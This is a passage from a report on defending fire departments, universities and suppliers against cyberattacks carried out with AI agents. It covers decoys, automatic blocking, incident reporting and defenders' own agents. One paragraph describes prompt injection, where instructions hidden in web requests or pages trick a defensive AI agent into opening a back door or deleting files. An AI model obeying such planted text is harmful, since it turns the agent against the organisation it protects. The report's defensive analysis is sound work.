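No employee has a reason to use a decoy, such as a fake account or password, so any use of one is a strong sign of an intruder. Decoys should work especially well against agents that try everything they find. Suppose an intruder finds 20 passwords and can't tell which four are fake. A person who tries one has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, while an agent that tries five has a 72% chance.

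Fake weaknesses can also waste an attacker's time. If he spends 15 minutes checking each finding, and the fakes raise the share of false findings from half to two-thirds, his checking time per real weakness would rise from 30 minutes to 45. This doesn't work against an attacker who skips the checking and lets his agents try everything, but that attacker is more likely to set off alarms.

A decoy's alarm seems more dependable than the text Tracebit plants in decoys to stop an attacking model, because an attacker who knows about the text can probably filter it out. There is little public evidence of how often decoys catch agents outside trials run by the companies that sell them.

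Defenders also have to act on alerts quickly. In the attack on the internet provider, the intruder was querying subscribers' details about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Few security teams could read an alert, investigate it and respond in that time, so software has to take the first step, such as by suspending an account or cutting a connection.

Automatic blocking that mistakenly locks a dispatcher out during a fire could do more harm than a data theft. A fire department could start by using it for administration pages and bulk downloads, where a mistaken block causes an hour's inconvenience, and have a person decide whether to block a dispatcher's screen.

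Security software on individual computers can also help. The FBI reports that it blocked attempts to move from one machine to the servers that control Windows accounts. But ARTEX's agents looked for Windows machines without one such product, so an organisation that protects 95% of its computers may still be attacked through the other 5%.

### Organisations with few security staff

Besides tightening the links between its systems, Taoyuan's fire department promised to do the following, according to 張:

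- watch for abnormal logins and log entries
- install software that detects suspicious behaviour on its computers
- block malicious network addresses
- run regular penetration tests

Most of these measures help the department notice an attack, which makes sense when attacks are fast and noisy. Blocking individual addresses is probably the weakest measure, because an attacker can rent a new one within minutes. Blocking whole countries might do more, since investigators allege that the hackers worked through rented servers abroad, and a Taiwanese dispatch system has little reason to accept foreign connections. The hackers could have rented a server in Taiwan instead, but Taiwanese police could have obtained its records more easily.

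The department doesn't mention who will respond to an alert at three in the morning. Fire departments have people awake at that hour, but they are rarely security specialists. Giving a duty officer a phone number to call and permission to disconnect a system would cost little and could save several hours.

Universities have a different problem, because they run so many systems. BOSSAI's list had about 11 entries for each Thai institution, and some probably belonged to departments that had forgotten them. A university with two security specialists can hardly protect every faculty's old website. It would do better to list its systems, switch off those nobody uses and put the rest behind one well-protected login.

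Small suppliers can put larger organisations at risk. The dispatch-technology vendor's customers, for example, had no easy way to know about its default password. A fire department could write the basic remedies into its contracts and ask for the results of an outside test. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, which attackers can use to reach bigger companies.

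One such attack went through customers of ConnectWise, which sells a cloud backup service. The FBI's notice says the attack gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer areas in a cloud service). The version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. This much weaker claim may be a correction, but even a failed attempt on that scale shows why attackers are interested in suppliers.

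In 2026, Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security advised organisations of all sizes to add a second login step, limit access rights as much as possible, keep offline backups, and shut down unnecessary services and test interfaces, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats*. The last measure is relevant to the Kaohsiung case, where the hacker began with a demonstration server. The agency also promised small and medium-sized businesses more support through TWCERT/CC, Taiwan's computer emergency team.

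The agency wants organisations to shift some effort from prevention to quick recovery. This is good advice against ransomware, but it would have done less for BOSSAI's victims, because restoring files from a backup doesn't undo the theft of patient records. Holding less data is a better defence against theft. If Taipei's fire department had moved its 2018 patient data offline, the agents would have found far less on the open platform.

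### What no single victim can do

One organisation can't tell whether an attack on it is part of a campaign, so somebody has to collect reports from many. Florian Schütz, the director of Switzerland's NCSC, gave an official count on 26 November, for example. According to The Hacker News, attackers with AI agents had carried out five confirmed attacks in the country, and four succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption.

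Two days earlier, the NCSC had written that the agents had succeeded in every case it knew of. It hasn't explained the change, but it may have received a report of a failed attack in between.

Four out of five is a poor estimate of how often such attacks succeed, because an organisation may never notice a failed attack or may not think it worth reporting. Small and medium-sized companies were among the victims and reported voluntarily, so others may not have reported at all. Since April 2025 Swiss law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but most small companies have no such duty. The advisory also doesn't explain how the agency decided that an agent was involved, which is often hard to tell from a victim's logs.

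Even so, the agency warned the whole country after only five reports within days. It also shares technical signs of these attacks with infrastructure operators. Small companies would benefit from the same information, though many would need software that could use it automatically.

A duty to report doesn't help when victims don't know about the attack. Thai law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours from when it learns of a personal data leak to report it to the regulator. Researchers who find an attacker's server are sometimes the only people who can tell the victims.

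Some evidence suggests that warnings work. The Taiwanese agency in the March report cut its system's external connections after outsiders told it about the flaw, and Taoyuan's fire department also acted on intelligence. Taiwan's cyber institute sent alerts from around 20 July, during that month's campaign against the government, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days*. A four-day attack can easily finish before a warning reaches everyone, so researchers shouldn't wait until their report is ready to warn people.

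Researchers have a reason to wait before warning victims, because a victim who suddenly fixes a vulnerability may alert the attacker, who can then wipe the server. Acronis learned a lot by watching BOSSAI for 12 days, but the agents may have robbed more organisations in that time. A reasonable compromise is to warn confirmed victims immediately through the national computer emergency team, then warn those the attacker has only listed, and publish last. Hunt.io and Diachenko did something close to this when they told Thailand's authorities a week before publishing.

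Taking attack tools off the internet has had less effect. ARTEX's developer made the original unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly exposed ARTEX control panels, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher.

### Defenders' own agents

The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from work on finding software flaws, such as trusted companies' use of Claude Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and customers install the update. This work also offers little evidence about whether an agent can stop an attack in progress.

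Britain's National Cyber Security Centre hopes that "red" agents will look for weaknesses and "blue" agents will detect and contain attacks as they happen, according to Futurescot. This is still a plan, and public evidence that blue agents have stopped real attacks is hard to find.

A small organisation could already benefit from a red agent. Shankar's agents found real weaknesses in forgotten hobby projects within hours, and a university could run a similar test on its old websites. Some findings would be false, but the university's staff could check them more easily than an outsider because they can read the code or try a finding on a copy of the system. They can also show a commercial model's maker that the university owns the systems.

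Defensive AI agents are riskier because they need the power to block accounts and must read text that attackers control. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web request, which the agent would then read in the log. Taiwan's digital ministry warned in March that instructions hidden in web pages can trick an AI agent into opening a back door or deleting files. It recommends temporary access rights and human approval for risky actions, but defenders have little time to wait for approval during such an attack. For now, simple automatic rules for the first response seem safer than an agent with broad powers.

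### The objection that none of this is new

Experts have been telling organisations to change default passwords and install updates for decades, yet BOSSAI's agents still found many victims. The Swiss advisory now makes six recommendations, and the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* promotes "five urgent steps" in Northern Ireland. A sceptic could fairly ask why another list would work any better.

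Every large organisation has flaws, so Schütz's remark that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without one, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Swiss cyber chief*, is true but doesn't help defenders much. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more realistic warning in The Record. He expects AI to uncover so many hidden flaws that organisations will face a "patch wave". The centre traces the problem partly to decades of technical debt, the old systems and shortcuts that organisations have put off fixing. A fire department can't fix all of these in a month, even with a checklist.

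The basics have also worked better than the objection suggests. BOSSAI's operator chose 45 Thai institutions that looked vulnerable, and his agents confirmed SQL injection at only five. The agents probably missed some flaws, but many of the other 40 institutions may have had the basics in place. Well-maintained systems also withstood the FortiGate attacker and the attack on Monterrey's water utility.

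Security advice often fails because it depends on thousands of busy people remembering to follow it. Software makers can remove many of those decisions. They can prevent a program from starting until its owner sets a new password, and programming tools can make parameterised queries the normal way to write a search form. Since April 2024, British law has banned makers from selling internet-connected consumer devices with the same default password on every unit. That law wouldn't cover a fire-dispatch database in Taiwan, but a similar rule for business software would deal with one of BOSSAI's ways in.

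The basics have limits, because nobody can install an update that doesn't exist yet. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the makers knew about them) in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Defenders therefore also need fewer exposed systems and faster alarms. In the AI Security Institute's December test, strong security controls alone didn't stop OpenAI's newest models, though people responding to good alarms might have.
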